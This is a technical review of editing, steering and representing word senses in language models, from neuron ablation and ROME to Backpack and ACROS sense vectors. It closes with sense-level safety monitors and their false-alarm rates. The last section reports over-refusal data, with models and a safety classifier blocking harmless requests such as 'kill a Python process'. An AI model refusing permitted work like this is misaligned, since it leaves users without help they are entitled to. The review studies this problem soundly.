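Changing a word's hidden state can correct an answer in models with up to 13 billion parameters, so an unresolved sense is probably a cause of some errors. But the largest gains depended on choosing the layers separately for each question, and Wang's near-complete recovery required changing the hidden states of the definition and the question as well as those of the word. Adding a clear cue to the prompt is a simpler way to correct these errors, and the evidence for it is currently better.

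## Editing and steering an ordinary model by word sense

Someone adapting a language model may want to change what it writes about computer viruses without changing what it writes about flu. An ordinary transformer has no separate vector for each sense of "virus", unlike a Backpack model or one modified with ACROS, the method in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026). They therefore have to find neurons or directions that carry one sense and change only those. Experiments on language models have so far had only weak success at this. The best steering results concern a choice between two different words rather than two senses of one word.

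Judging an edit takes at least two measurements, one for the sense it should change and one for the sense it should leave alone, where any change is collateral damage. Many experiments use perplexity, the exponential of the model's average prediction loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An edit that damages a sense raises the perplexity of sentences that use it.

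Ait Hou and Hwa combine the two measurements into one number:

specificity = |change on the target sense − change on the other sense|

If the target sense's perplexity rises by 2 and the other sense's stays the same, the specificity is 2. It is also 2 if the target's rises by 1 and the other's falls by 1, or if the target's stays the same and the other's falls by 2. The two separate changes are therefore more informative than the combined score.

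### Removing the neurons for one sense

Ait Hou and Hwa sorted GPT-2's MLP neurons by how differently each responds to a word's two senses. For 53 words, they then ablated four groups of 142 neurons, about twelve per layer. They replaced each neuron's activation at the ambiguous word with its average over the dataset and measured the change in perplexity.

| Neurons removed | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
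|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change on sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Removing either group of selective neurons does most of its damage to the intended sense, as an editor would want. Ait Hou and Hwa report that removing selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones. That figure comes from averaging the specificities for sense A (0.66) and sense B (2.52), then dividing by the specificity for sense-blind neurons (0.24). The separate ratios are 2.8 for sense A and 10.5 for sense B. Random neurons are a more natural baseline, and their specificity of 0.32 lowers the ratios to 2.1 and 7.9.

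Removing random neurons changed perplexity on sense A by −0.64, a larger change than the +0.55 from removing the neurons selective for that sense. Only the sense-B result clearly exceeds the effect of removing random neurons.

The difference between the two senses is odd because, if "A" and "B" were arbitrary labels, the effects should be similar after averaging over 53 words. Sense B might usually be the rarer sense, or a few difficult sentences might dominate the average. Difficult sentences can dominate because an ablation that raises the loss by 0.03 adds about one point to a perplexity of 30 but 15 points to a perplexity of 500. Comparing changes in loss would avoid this problem.

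Some of the specificity follows from how the neurons were chosen. A neuron selective for sense A is, by definition, more active on sense A. If its activation on sense B is close to its average, replacing its activation with that average mainly changes the sense-A sentences. The experiment shows that these changes affect the model's predictions.

Another test, which doesn't use perplexity, supports that finding. A model should favour words such as "loan" and "account" after "bank" in a financial sentence, and "river" and "shore" in a sentence about a river. On sentences that Ait Hou and Hwa had held out, GPT-2 favoured the right words 73% of the time. Removing selective neurons lowered this by 8 points, while removing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one. Guessing between two senses gives 50%, so removing the selective neurons eliminated about a third of the model's advantage over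 guessing. Much of the information about the sense is outside those neurons, as the probe on random neurons had suggested.

Ratios for single words can be misleading when the baseline is small. For "match", removing selective neurons from layer 6 was 5.5 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones, but the two specificities were only about 0.055 and 0.010. The advantage of selective neurons also shrinks in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing them changed the predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence, three to five times as much as removing other neurons. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the factor was between 1.2 and 2.1.

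Earlier work had also found few neurons that separate senses. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, built 297 tests, each contrasting sentences that use a word in one sense with sentences that use it in another. They looked for a single neuron whose highest activation in the sentence separated the two groups almost perfectly. They searched 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large and found such a neuron for only 10 of the 297 tests. No model had one for more than 17. The sense labels were approximate, so errors may have caused the search to miss some good neurons.

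### How ROME rewrites an association

Deleting neurons can damage a sense but can't give the model a new answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that can, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). For example, it can change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle".

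"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" edits the MLP layers, a choice based on an experiment on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Space Needle", lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the MLP's original output in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring the attention output there recovered only 1.6 points.

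ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory. The neurons' activations form a key k, and the matrix turns it into a value v = Wk. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) An edit has three steps:

1. Average the activations at the subject's last token over about 50 texts with random beginnings. The result is the subject's key, k\*.
2. Search for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer while keeping its general description of the subject nearly the same.
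3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C records how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by u · k, so u · k is the share of the edit that carries over to that key.

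In tests on 7,500 false statements, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the question was reworded. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4%. Researchers still use ROME. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, uses it to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL.

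Two senses of one word are harder to edit separately than the similar subjects in these tests, which had different names. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, makes many edits at once, and edits to the same subject name conflict. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) addresses this related problem. Also, the random beginnings in step 1 seldom contain a cue to the word's sense, so the average key for "bank" represents the word in general or its most common sense. To change only the river sense, an editor would need beginnings that point to rivers.

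### Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa tried to make ROME more precise by letting it change only the weights of sense-selective neurons. A layer with three neurons shows why this might help. One neuron responds to the word "bank", one to finance and one to rivers. For simplicity, C is the identity matrix, which leaves k\* unchanged. The edit targets the financial sense of "bank", and the last two columns show how much of the edit carries over to each use.

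| Use | Activations (word, finance, river) | Standard edit | Restricted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" (financial) | (3, 1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| "Bank" (river) | (3, 0, 1) | 90% | 0% |
| "Loan" | (0, 1, 0) | 10% | 100% |

The standard edit relies mainly on the word neuron, which is equally active for both senses. With a realistic C, it might rely on that neuron even more, because ROME gives more weight to neurons that are seldom active in other text. The restricted edit leaves the river sense unchanged, but it applies in full to "loan", which activates the same finance neuron. A test of only the word's other sense would miss this damage.

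In the real experiment, Ait Hou and Hwa used ROME to change the prediction for one sense and measured the damage to the other. Restricting the edit helped slightly:

| Neurons that the edit could change | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective only | 0.540 |
| All (standard ROME) | 0.519 |
| Sense-blind only | 0.512 |

The paper doesn't define this selectivity score. If it is the target sense's share of the total change, a score of 0.5 means that both senses changed equally. A standard edit would then change the other sense 93% as much as the target, and a restricted edit would change it 85% as much, so most of the unwanted change would remain.

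Restricted edits had a small but statistically significant average gain over standard edits (0.021, p = 0.002). The gain was largest in layer 7, at 0.046, but choosing the best layer after seeing the results tends to exaggerate an effect.

Ait Hou and Hwa also don't report how often the restricted edits produced the intended new prediction, or how edits restricted to random neurons performed. If the restricted edits changed the target less, they might appear more precise partly because they were less successful. The result suggests that sense-selective neurons are a slightly better place to edit, but it doesn't provide a way to edit one sense alone.

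### Steering with lists of clues

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's hidden states during generation to push the output towards a chosen meaning or behaviour. It leaves the weights unchanged. The usual way to make one is to take the average hidden state for prompts with the desired property and subtract the average for prompts without it. It isn't obvious which prompts to use for a word.

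Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, build them from clues, as in a word-guessing game. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", one prompt asks it to guess a word from "money, finance, teller, account". The other uses "money, finance, bonds, reserve". Neither prompt contains the answer, and the clues they share should largely cancel in the subtraction. The vector and its use are:

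δ = average of [h(clues for "bank") − h(clues for "treasury")]

h′ = h + αδ

Here h(clues) is the hidden state at the prompt's last token in a chosen layer, and α sets the strength. GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduced them to about 130. The most important filter kept a pair only if a probe could tell its two lists apart using the model's hidden states. Without that filter, the main score fell from 1.28 to 0.84.

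Wang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B in layer 11 and Qwen2.5-7B in layer 8, the layer where Ma and colleagues found that this Qwen model separates homonyms best. They tested 15 target nouns with three types of unfinished sentence. For "bank", a target context was about depositing a paycheck, a related context was about government reserves, and an unrelated one was about a vaccine appointment. GPT-4o scored how far steering had moved the completion towards the target word, from 0 for no improvement to 2 for a clear one.

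| Llama-3.1-8B | Target contexts | Related contexts | Unrelated contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLexSteer: score | 1.28 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| AutoLexSteer: rise in perplexity | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Embedding baseline: score | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Embedding baseline: rise in perplexity | 2.17 | 1.71 | 1.42 |

The baseline, which subtracts the starting embedding of "treasury" from that of "bank", steers less and does more damage. Qwen's average scores with AutoLexSteer were slightly lower, at 1.18, 0.61 and 0.17.

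The 0.66 for related contexts measures steering better than the 1.28 for target contexts. In a related context, the unsteered model tends to write "treasury", so the vector has to change the word. In a target context, the model already tends to write "bank", because Wang and colleagues kept only sentences for which the model produced the intended word in at least 60% of samples. That leaves little room for improvement, and they give no unsteered score to compare with the 1.28. A score of 0.66 is about a third of the maximum, so steering often failed or only partly worked.

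Averaging the vectors from five source words, including "treasury", "lender" and "fund", raised the score in related contexts to 0.79. The score was 0.59 for related words that Wang and colleagues had left out of the average, so the vector isn't limited to the words used to build it.

GPT-4o wrote the clues and test sentences and judged the results, so its own associations could affect every stage. As a check, three people rated 200 completions, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority on success or failure 87% of the time.

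AutoLexSteer doesn't show that a model can be steered between senses of one word. Wang and colleagues chose target words whose dominant sense accounted for at least 70% of uses. Their "bank" vector separates "bank" from "treasury", and both words belong to finance. The financial clues they share cancel out, so the construction doesn't make the vector point from rivers towards money.

The only sign of a sense problem is in one example, where the baseline continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", using the right word in the wrong sense. Adding the starting embedding of "bank" can bring in the river sense too, because that embedding mixes both senses. With AutoLexSteer, the completion was "bank for safekeeping".

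### Steering between two senses of one word

In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) steered GPT-2 Large towards one sense of "lead" by fixing selected neurons at their typical values for that sense. When they fixed 50 neurons for the sense of a lead in a race, a story that began "Once upon a time" mentioned starting at the front and a podium. When they fixed 100 neurons for the metal, the story mentioned nickel, zinc and copper.

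Suau and colleagues give one example for each sense of "lead" and no scores. Neither example contains the word itself, so they show that the method can change the topic, but not that it can change how the model interprets an ambiguous word. Setting a concept's neurons to zero did not remove the concept, which suggests that steering towards a sense may be easier than deleting it.

In *Schrödinger's Bat*, White and Cotterell (2022) changed the sense of a single word in the image generator Stable Diffusion. They wrote prompts in sets of three, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". They estimated one direction for the animal and one for the sports equipment from the differences between the vectors for "bat". In an ambiguous prompt, they then removed both directions from the vector for "bat" and added back the one they wanted, leaving the vectors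 for all other words unchanged.

The generated images shifted towards the chosen sense for "bat" and other words such as "crane" and "seal". Success is easy to judge from a picture, because it shows an animal, a baseball bat, or sometimes both. But White and Cotterell edited the finished encoding of the prompt, whereas a language model would have to carry the changed sense through its remaining layers and into the words it generates later.

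The same design would work for a language model. Some of Scott and colleagues' sentences contain suitable words. In "bus terminal" and "computer terminal", the cue comes first and "terminal" is a noun both times, and the same is true of "filter" in "paper filter" and "web filter". "Scroll" and "block" are less suitable because each is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other.

For "terminal", the experimenter would average the word's hidden states over many sentences of each kind and subtract one average from the other. The next step is to add this vector only at "terminal" in a new, ambiguous sentence, such as "She walked over to the terminal and". The score would be the change in

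log P("boarded the bus") − log P("typed a command")

where each probability is for the whole continuation. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it should move the score the other way. Three controls would show whether the vector really changes the sense:

- Add the same vector at "door" in "She walked over to the door and". If the score rises as much as it does for "terminal", the vector carries the topic of transport, not a sense of the word.
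- Add an equally long vector made from two sets of sentences that are both about bus terminals. This measures the effect of an irrelevant change.
- Add the vector to sentences in which "terminal" clearly means one thing, and to unrelated text. This measures collateral damage.

The control with "door" matters most, because two senses of a homonym usually belong to different topics. AutoLexSteer's shared clues remove much of the topic when both words concern money, but few clues fit both a bus terminal and a computer terminal. The experimenter should also compare the vector with writing "bus terminal" in the prompt, because a vector that works less well than one extra word has little practical use.

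## Building explicit sense vectors into a model

Researchers can give every word several vectors from the start and make the model predict from them, rather than edit an ordinary transformer. They can then look up a word's vectors instead of searching for them among neurons or sparse autoencoder features. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known model of this kind and called its vectors sense vectors, although they match dictionary senses only loosely.

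### Predicting from a weighted sum

A Backpack has k sense vectors for each token in its vocabulary, usually 16, and they are the same in every sentence. To predict the next token at position i, it adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij c_ℓ(x_j)

logit of w = e_w · o_i

Here x_j is the token at position j, c_ℓ(x_j) is its ℓ-th sense vector, and e_w is the embedding of a possible next token w. Only the weights α_ℓij depend on context. A transformer inside the Backpack computes them from the text with a softmax, so they are never negative and, for each ℓ, sum to 1 over the tokens.

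Suppose one sense vector of "bank" adds 5 to the logit of "loan" at a weight of 1. If the model gives that vector a weight of 0.8 in a particular sentence, it adds exactly 4, and at a weight of 0.1 it adds 0.5. In an ordinary transformer, the effect of "bank" can't be calculated this exactly, because later layers keep transforming whatever the word contributes.

The design reduces performance somewhat. Hewitt and colleagues' largest Backpack, with 170 million parameters, had a perplexity of 20.1 on web text, against 20.2 for a transformer with 124 million, and took about 1.4 times as long to run. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs at 70 million parameters each, and the Backpack scored 24.60 against the transformer's 21.09.

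Most of the perplexity gap between the Backpack and a standard transformer comes from depth, because the sense vectors use up parameters that could otherwise go to more layers. A transformer with only the Backpack's eight layers scored 23.38. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that adding up fixed vectors may limit what a model can express, but when Skianis and colleagues put a nonlinear network after the sum, perplexity fell only to 23.97.

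### What the vectors learn

To see what a sense vector does, Hewitt and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits it raises most. One vector for "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled". These vectors reflect different contexts for the word rather than different meanings.

Sense vectors with the same number tend to have a similar effect across many words, probably because one small network computes all the vectors from the word embeddings. Sense vector 3 mostly predicts the next piece of text, such as "cutter" after "pizza". Vector 12 promotes related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty", and vector 14 promotes typical objects of verbs, such as "bridges" for "build". Hewitt and colleagues say that the vectors don't align with traditional word senses.

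The results for ambiguous words are mixed. Skianis and colleagues trained a Backpack of the original design, and its two vectors most specific to "rock" both blended geology with music. One of them promoted "punk", "metal" and "shale". Their own variant had one vector for the mineral and another for the music. It computes each weight as the difference between two softmaxes, so weights can be negative, which lets the context subtract a sense rather than only ignore it. The change reduced the perplexity gap to the transformer by 31%.

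For "bank", they measured the weight that the word's own vectors receive in one sentence about a river and one about finance:

| Model and vector | River sentence | Financial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original, finance vector | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Original, river vector | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Variant, finance vector | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Variant, river vector | −0.10 | −0.50 |

The variant strongly suppresses river words in the financial sentence, which the original can't do. However, it also gives the river vector a negative weight in the river sentence, and both models give the finance vector a larger weight than the river vector in that sentence. The context moves the weights in the right direction but doesn't make the river vector dominant at "bank", although "river" and other words in the sentence contribute their own vectors.

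Subtraction also doesn't seem to exist mainly for disambiguation. When the team removed it from a trained model, the loss rose by 2.45 after words with one WordNet sense and by 2.24 after words with eight or more. On the Word-in-Context pairs, every measure they tried was right only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the hidden states of the underlying transformer did no better, so tests on models this small can't settle whether subtraction is mainly for disambiguation.

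### Moving "MacBook" from Apple to HP

Since a sense vector is the same in every sentence, a change to it takes effect wherever the model uses it. Hewitt and colleagues used this to change which company the model associates with "MacBook". Let c be a sense vector of "MacBook", r the embedding of "Apple" and a the embedding of "HP". The edit is

c′ = c + (c · r / |r|²) (a / φ − r), where φ = |a|² / |r|²

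The product c · r is the amount that the vector adds to the logit of "Apple". If a and r are perpendicular, the edit reduces this amount to zero and raises the logit of "HP" by the same amount. A vector that never promoted "Apple" stays as it was. (The printed formula divides by the squared length of one of Apple's sense vectors, but the projection that Hewitt and colleagues describe requires |r|².)

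After the edit, the model wrote about the MacBook and HP's "Linux-based computing strategy". Hewitt and colleagues present this as a qualitative proof of concept. They give sample texts but don't report a success rate or measure unintended effects.

For many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", sense vector 10 makes the stereotypical pronoun more likely. Removing this vector from the job title reduced the gender bias. On average, the likelier of "he" and "she" was 4.34 times as probable as the other before the edit and 2.88 times as probable after it.

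### Sense finetuning

In these experiments, people chose the vectors by hand. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, automated the choice. Their method, sense finetuning, starts from a single simple example, such as "The capital of Nauru is Yaren". It scores each of the model's 804,112 sense vectors by

score = weight in the example − λ × average weight in ordinary text

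Ordinary training then adjusts only the ten or so highest-scoring vectors. For "Nauru", these include vectors of the word piece "aur", which training changes so that the model is more likely to predict "Yaren".

The team tested the method on six tasks, including capitals, company heads, stereotypes and verb agreement. The test sentences were more complex than the examples, and the model's loss on general text could rise by at most a fixed fraction. The table gives the average gain in success rate, in percentage points, for the 170-million-parameter Backpack. LoRA is a common method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices.

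| Permitted rise in loss | Sense finetuning | Finetuning all weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.001% | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Sense finetuning has the clearest advantage under the strictest limit, but two tasks account for most of it. Balancing "he" and "she" improved by 12.0 points and the agreement of rare verbs by 10.6, while the other four tasks gained 1.6 on average. Under the two looser limits, sense finetuning also made the model somewhat worse on related text, where its behavior should have stayed the same.

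Hewitt and colleagues also transferred the improvement to GPT-J, an ordinary transformer 35 times larger than the Backpack, by adding the change in the Backpack's log probabilities to GPT-J's own. Under the strictest limit, this gained 4.1 points, while the better way of finetuning GPT-J directly gained 1.0. Direct finetuning was better under the looser limits.

None of the six tasks tests whether editing one sense of a homonym affects the other. If the vectors for "rock" blend geology with music, as they did in the original Backpack, an edit meant for one sense would probably affect both.

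### Why an existing model doesn't convert

A Backpack must be trained from scratch, and nobody has published one near the size of a leading model. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji first tried to convert an ordinary transformer, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, by making it predict from 32 sense vectors per token.

| Version | Perplexity | Facts completed correctly |
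|---|---|---|
| Original SmolLM2 | 25.1 | 31.6% |
| Converted, then trained further on text | 356.9 | 7.0% |
| Converted and trained to imitate the original | 196.3 | 4.2% |
| The same, with the original layers frozen | 236.9 | 12.5% |

Cruz and Aji explain the failure geometrically. SmolLM2's final hidden states have 960 dimensions. The 32 most important directions capture 84.9% of their variance, and it takes 287 to capture 95%. They argue that a mixture of 32 vectors can't carry everything the model needs for its predictions.

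They concede that this isn't a proof, because each token has its own 32 vectors. That weakens the argument considerably, since a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has far more than 960 vectors in total, and Backpacks trained from scratch predict reasonably well with 16 per token. The frozen version had about 127 GPU-hours of training, so the experiment shows that conversion fails with a modest amount of training, but longer training might still work.

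### A side path with a gate

Cruz and Aji's own method, ACROS, leaves the original model untouched and adds the sense vectors alongside it:

M_q = Σ_k Σ_j C_kqj E_kj

H_q = B_q + g M_q

logits_q = H_q Wᵀ

- E_kj is sense vector number k of the token at position j. A small trained network computes it from the token's embedding, so it doesn't depend on context. Cruz and Aji call each number k a slot.
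- C_kqj is the weight of that vector in the prediction at position q. A trained attention step calculates it from the original model's hidden states, using only positions up to q.
- M_q is the resulting mixture of sense vectors.
- B_q is the original model's final hidden state, and W is its output matrix. Both stay frozen.
- g is the gate, a single trained number for the whole model. It starts at zero, so at first the model's predictions are exactly the original ones.

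Training minimises three terms:

L = α L_CLM + (1 − α) τ² L_KD + λ L_div

L_CLM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. L_KD is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, after dividing both models' logits by τ = 2 to even out the probabilities. L_div is the average squared cosine similarity between a token's sense vectors, which discourages them from becoming copies of one another. Training used α = 0.5, λ = 0.005 and about 10.5 billion tokens.

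Perplexity stayed at 25.1, and the model completed 31.8% of the facts. These results are only a modest achievement, because the side path probably changes too little to do much harm. The gate ended at only −0.051, and the path contributes about 1.7% by Cruz and Aji's measure. The path adds 131 million parameters to a model of 362 million.

### Disambiguation without sense labels

To test whether the slots register a word's sense, Cruz and Aji recorded 32 activations, one per slot, for the word in its sentence. They did the same for each WordNet definition, written as in "bank: a financial institution", and chose the definition whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to the word's. The method used no sense labels. On 7,253 test items, it compares with others as follows:

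| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| BEM, trained on sense labels | 79.0 |
| Always choosing WordNet's first sense | 65.2 |
| ACROS | 64.95 |
| SmolLM2's ordinary hidden states, same matching procedure | 63.75 |
| Definition that SmolLM2 finds most probable | 56.24 |

ACROS scores 8.7 points higher than choosing the definition SmolLM2 rates most probable, but most of that gain comes from the matching procedure. Matching with the original hidden states already scores 63.75, so the slots add only 1.2 points, though the difference is statistically reliable. Cruz and Aji accept that the model already contained the information, but argue that ACROS makes it easier to use.

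The scores hardly vary with the design. ACROS scored 64.91 with eight slots instead of 32, 64.99 on Pythia-410M and 64.46 on OPT-350M, all within a point of the first-sense rule. A method that tended to choose the first sense would score about the same, and Cruz and Aji don't give separate results for words used in their less common senses. Those results would show much better whether the slots distinguish meanings.

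### Boosting a slot

The second test changes the model's output. Given a sentence with "article" in it, the prompt asks for a suitable substitute. People had already supplied answers, such as "story" and "piece". Cruz and Aji multiplied the contribution of one of the word's slots by 1.2 and measured the change in the log of the total probability of the human answers, weighted by how many people gave each. They counted any increase as a success. The 5,161 cases gave these results:

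| How the slot was chosen | Success | Mean change in log probability | KL divergence (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best slot, using the human answers | 100% | +0.00164 | 5.7 |
| Using the model's own top predictions | 89.8% | +0.00111 | 7.1 |
| Largest contribution | 49.6% | +0.000005 | 8.2 |
| Random | 50.6% | −0.000008 | 1.1 |

A small arbitrary change would raise the probability about 50% of the time. The 100% for the best slot means little, because if each of the 32 slots independently had a 50% chance of helping, the chance that none of them helped would be about one in four billion.

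The 89.8% is a real result, because that selector never saw the human answers, and slots with larger contributions did no better than chance. But the effect is tiny: an increase of 0.00111 in log probability takes the human answers from, say, 10% to 10.01%, which would almost never change what the model writes. If the effect kept growing in proportion, raising 10% to 11% would require multiplying the slot's contribution by about 18 instead of 1.2. Cruz and Aji kept the boost small to limit side effects, and they don't report results for larger boosts.

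The successful selector may also work for a reason that has little to do with senses. It picks a slot using the model's own top predictions, which often overlap with the human answers, so it could succeed just by making the model slightly more confident in what it already favoured. Lowering the temperature, a standard setting that sharpens all of a model's predictions, would be a useful control for this.

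### The comparison with ordinary hidden states

Cruz and Aji also changed single coordinates of SmolLM2's ordinary hidden state, using the human answers to choose the best one. Changing that coordinate raised the log probability by 0.01024, about 6.2 times as much as the best slot did, but the KL divergence was 31 times as large. They conclude that the slots steer more precisely.

The two edits differ in strength, though, and for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the strength. Making the slot edit 6.2 times as strong would multiply its KL divergence by about 39, slightly more than the 31-fold difference between the hidden-state edit and the original slot edit. The slots are therefore no more precise at equal effect. The same is true of Cruz and Aji's showcase example, "charge", where the hidden-state edit had 7.1 times the effect at 45 times the divergence. Strengthening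 the slot edit to match would multiply its divergence by about 50. The hidden-state search did have more options than ACROS, with 960 coordinates and two directions to choose from, compared with 32 slots.

The edits were also weaker in a larger model. With the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the gate stayed closer to zero, at −0.018, and the best slot's effect fell from 0.00164 to 0.00089. Cruz and Aji suggest that a better model needs the side path less, and that training would have to reward opening the gate.

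### Slots and dictionary senses

For "article", Cruz and Aji list the words nearest to five of the 32 slots:

| Slot | Nearest words | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | "articles", "published" | A published piece |
| 6 | "news", "newspaper", "press" | A news article |
| 21 | "ruling", "prosecute", "judiciary" | Legal language |
| 9 | "topic", "discussion", "interests" | A subject of discussion |
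| 25 | "substance", "content", "contribution" | What something contains |

Slots 14 and 6 divide what most dictionaries would treat as one sense, and slots 9 and 25 describe what an article is about rather than a meaning of the word "article". None of the five slots covers an article of clothing or the grammatical article "the". Because the gate is negative, the model also subtracts these vectors, so the words nearest a slot aren't necessarily the ones it promotes.

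Cruz and Aji define a sense as a direction that captures "a distinct lexical aspect of a token", rather than as a dictionary entry. In *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026) adapted an English Backpack to four other languages by aligning its sense vectors with translated text. They likewise say that the model's senses "are not discrete, interpretable categories". Every token gets the same number of vectors, however many dictionary meanings it has, and training rewards the vectors only for helping with prediction and, in ACROS, for differing from one another.

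The slots in ACROS may also capture less about words than a Backpack's vectors do. On WordSim-353, a set of word pairs that people rated for relatedness, similarity in the best ACROS slot correlates with the ratings at 0.487, compared with 0.749 for vector 12 in Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack. Skianis and colleagues got 0.475 using vectors taken directly from the attention heads of an ordinary transformer, without extra training. These comparisons are rough because the models differ in size and training data. Someone who wants a separate vector for each sense of words like "bank" would still have to check, word by word, whether ACROS or a Backpack provides them.

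## Monitoring text with sense-level features

A company that runs a chatbot may want a warning when a user threatens to shoot someone, but not when a user asks where to shoot a good photo. A monitor built on internal features would produce this warning from hidden states that the model already computes as it reads the message. In the simplest version, a probe multiplies the hidden state by trained weights, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Another version uses sparse autoencoder features, such as one that is active on text about violence.

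Such monitors are attractive because they need little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contrasts them with monitors that need another language model to process the text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) cites a probe for high-stakes conversations that rivalled fine-tuned language models while using up to a million times less computation.

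A monitor for violent text that responds to the word "shoot" in any sense would also flag harmless text about photography. Choosing features by their labels doesn't reliably prevent this, because many features don't distinguish between a word's senses, and labels can be misleading, as with feature 5132.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose 10,000 messages contain "shoot" and 100 of them use the violent sense. A sense detector that correctly classifies 90% of each group catches 90 of the 100 violent messages. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, which produces 990 false alarms.

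| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "shoot" | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Sense, 90% accurate on each group | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Sense, 99% accurate on each group | 99 | 99 | 50% |

The 90% detector is much better than the word detector, but eleven in twelve of its alarms are still false, and it misses ten violent messages. At least half of its alarms would be right only if it flagged at most 0.9% of the harmless messages.

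The usual metric for a monitor, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the danger is. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, the 90% detector has an AUROC of about 0.965, which looks excellent.

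The choice of harmless examples matters just as much. The word detector gives all 10,000 messages the same score, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. If the harmless examples were recipes and weather reports without the word "shoot", its AUROC would be 1.

Even a detector that always identified the sense of a word correctly would misjudge which texts are dangerous. A news report about a shooting uses the violent sense of "shoot" but is harmless, and a threat may not contain the word at all.

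### How often models refuse harmless requests

Nobody has published false-alarm rates for sense monitors, but needless refusals are a similar, well-documented problem. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as asking how to "kill a Python process" or "blow up a balloon". Llama 2 refused many of them, and the paper suggests that such models rely too much on individual words. Homonyms are only one of the set's ten types of safe request, according to *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* (2024). Another is figurative language, such as "to kill time".

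Newer models have nearly stopped refusing these requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 on several sets of requests that other researchers had labelled harmless. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the six models.

| Test set | Requests | Lowest | Highest |
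|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

Jordan doesn't give a separate rate for homonyms, but the XSTest percentages correspond to between one and seven refused requests per model. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each refused one request, so each refused at most one homonym request. The models now rarely show the problem XSTest was built to expose when tested on it, though they may have learned from its published examples.

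The table counts only refusals that the models wrote. Anthropic also runs a separate classifier that can stop a request to Opus 5. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped 17.4% of requests and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier, which is much closer to a monitor than to a chatbot, therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the needless refusals. Jordan doesn't report whether it uses hidden states or only text.

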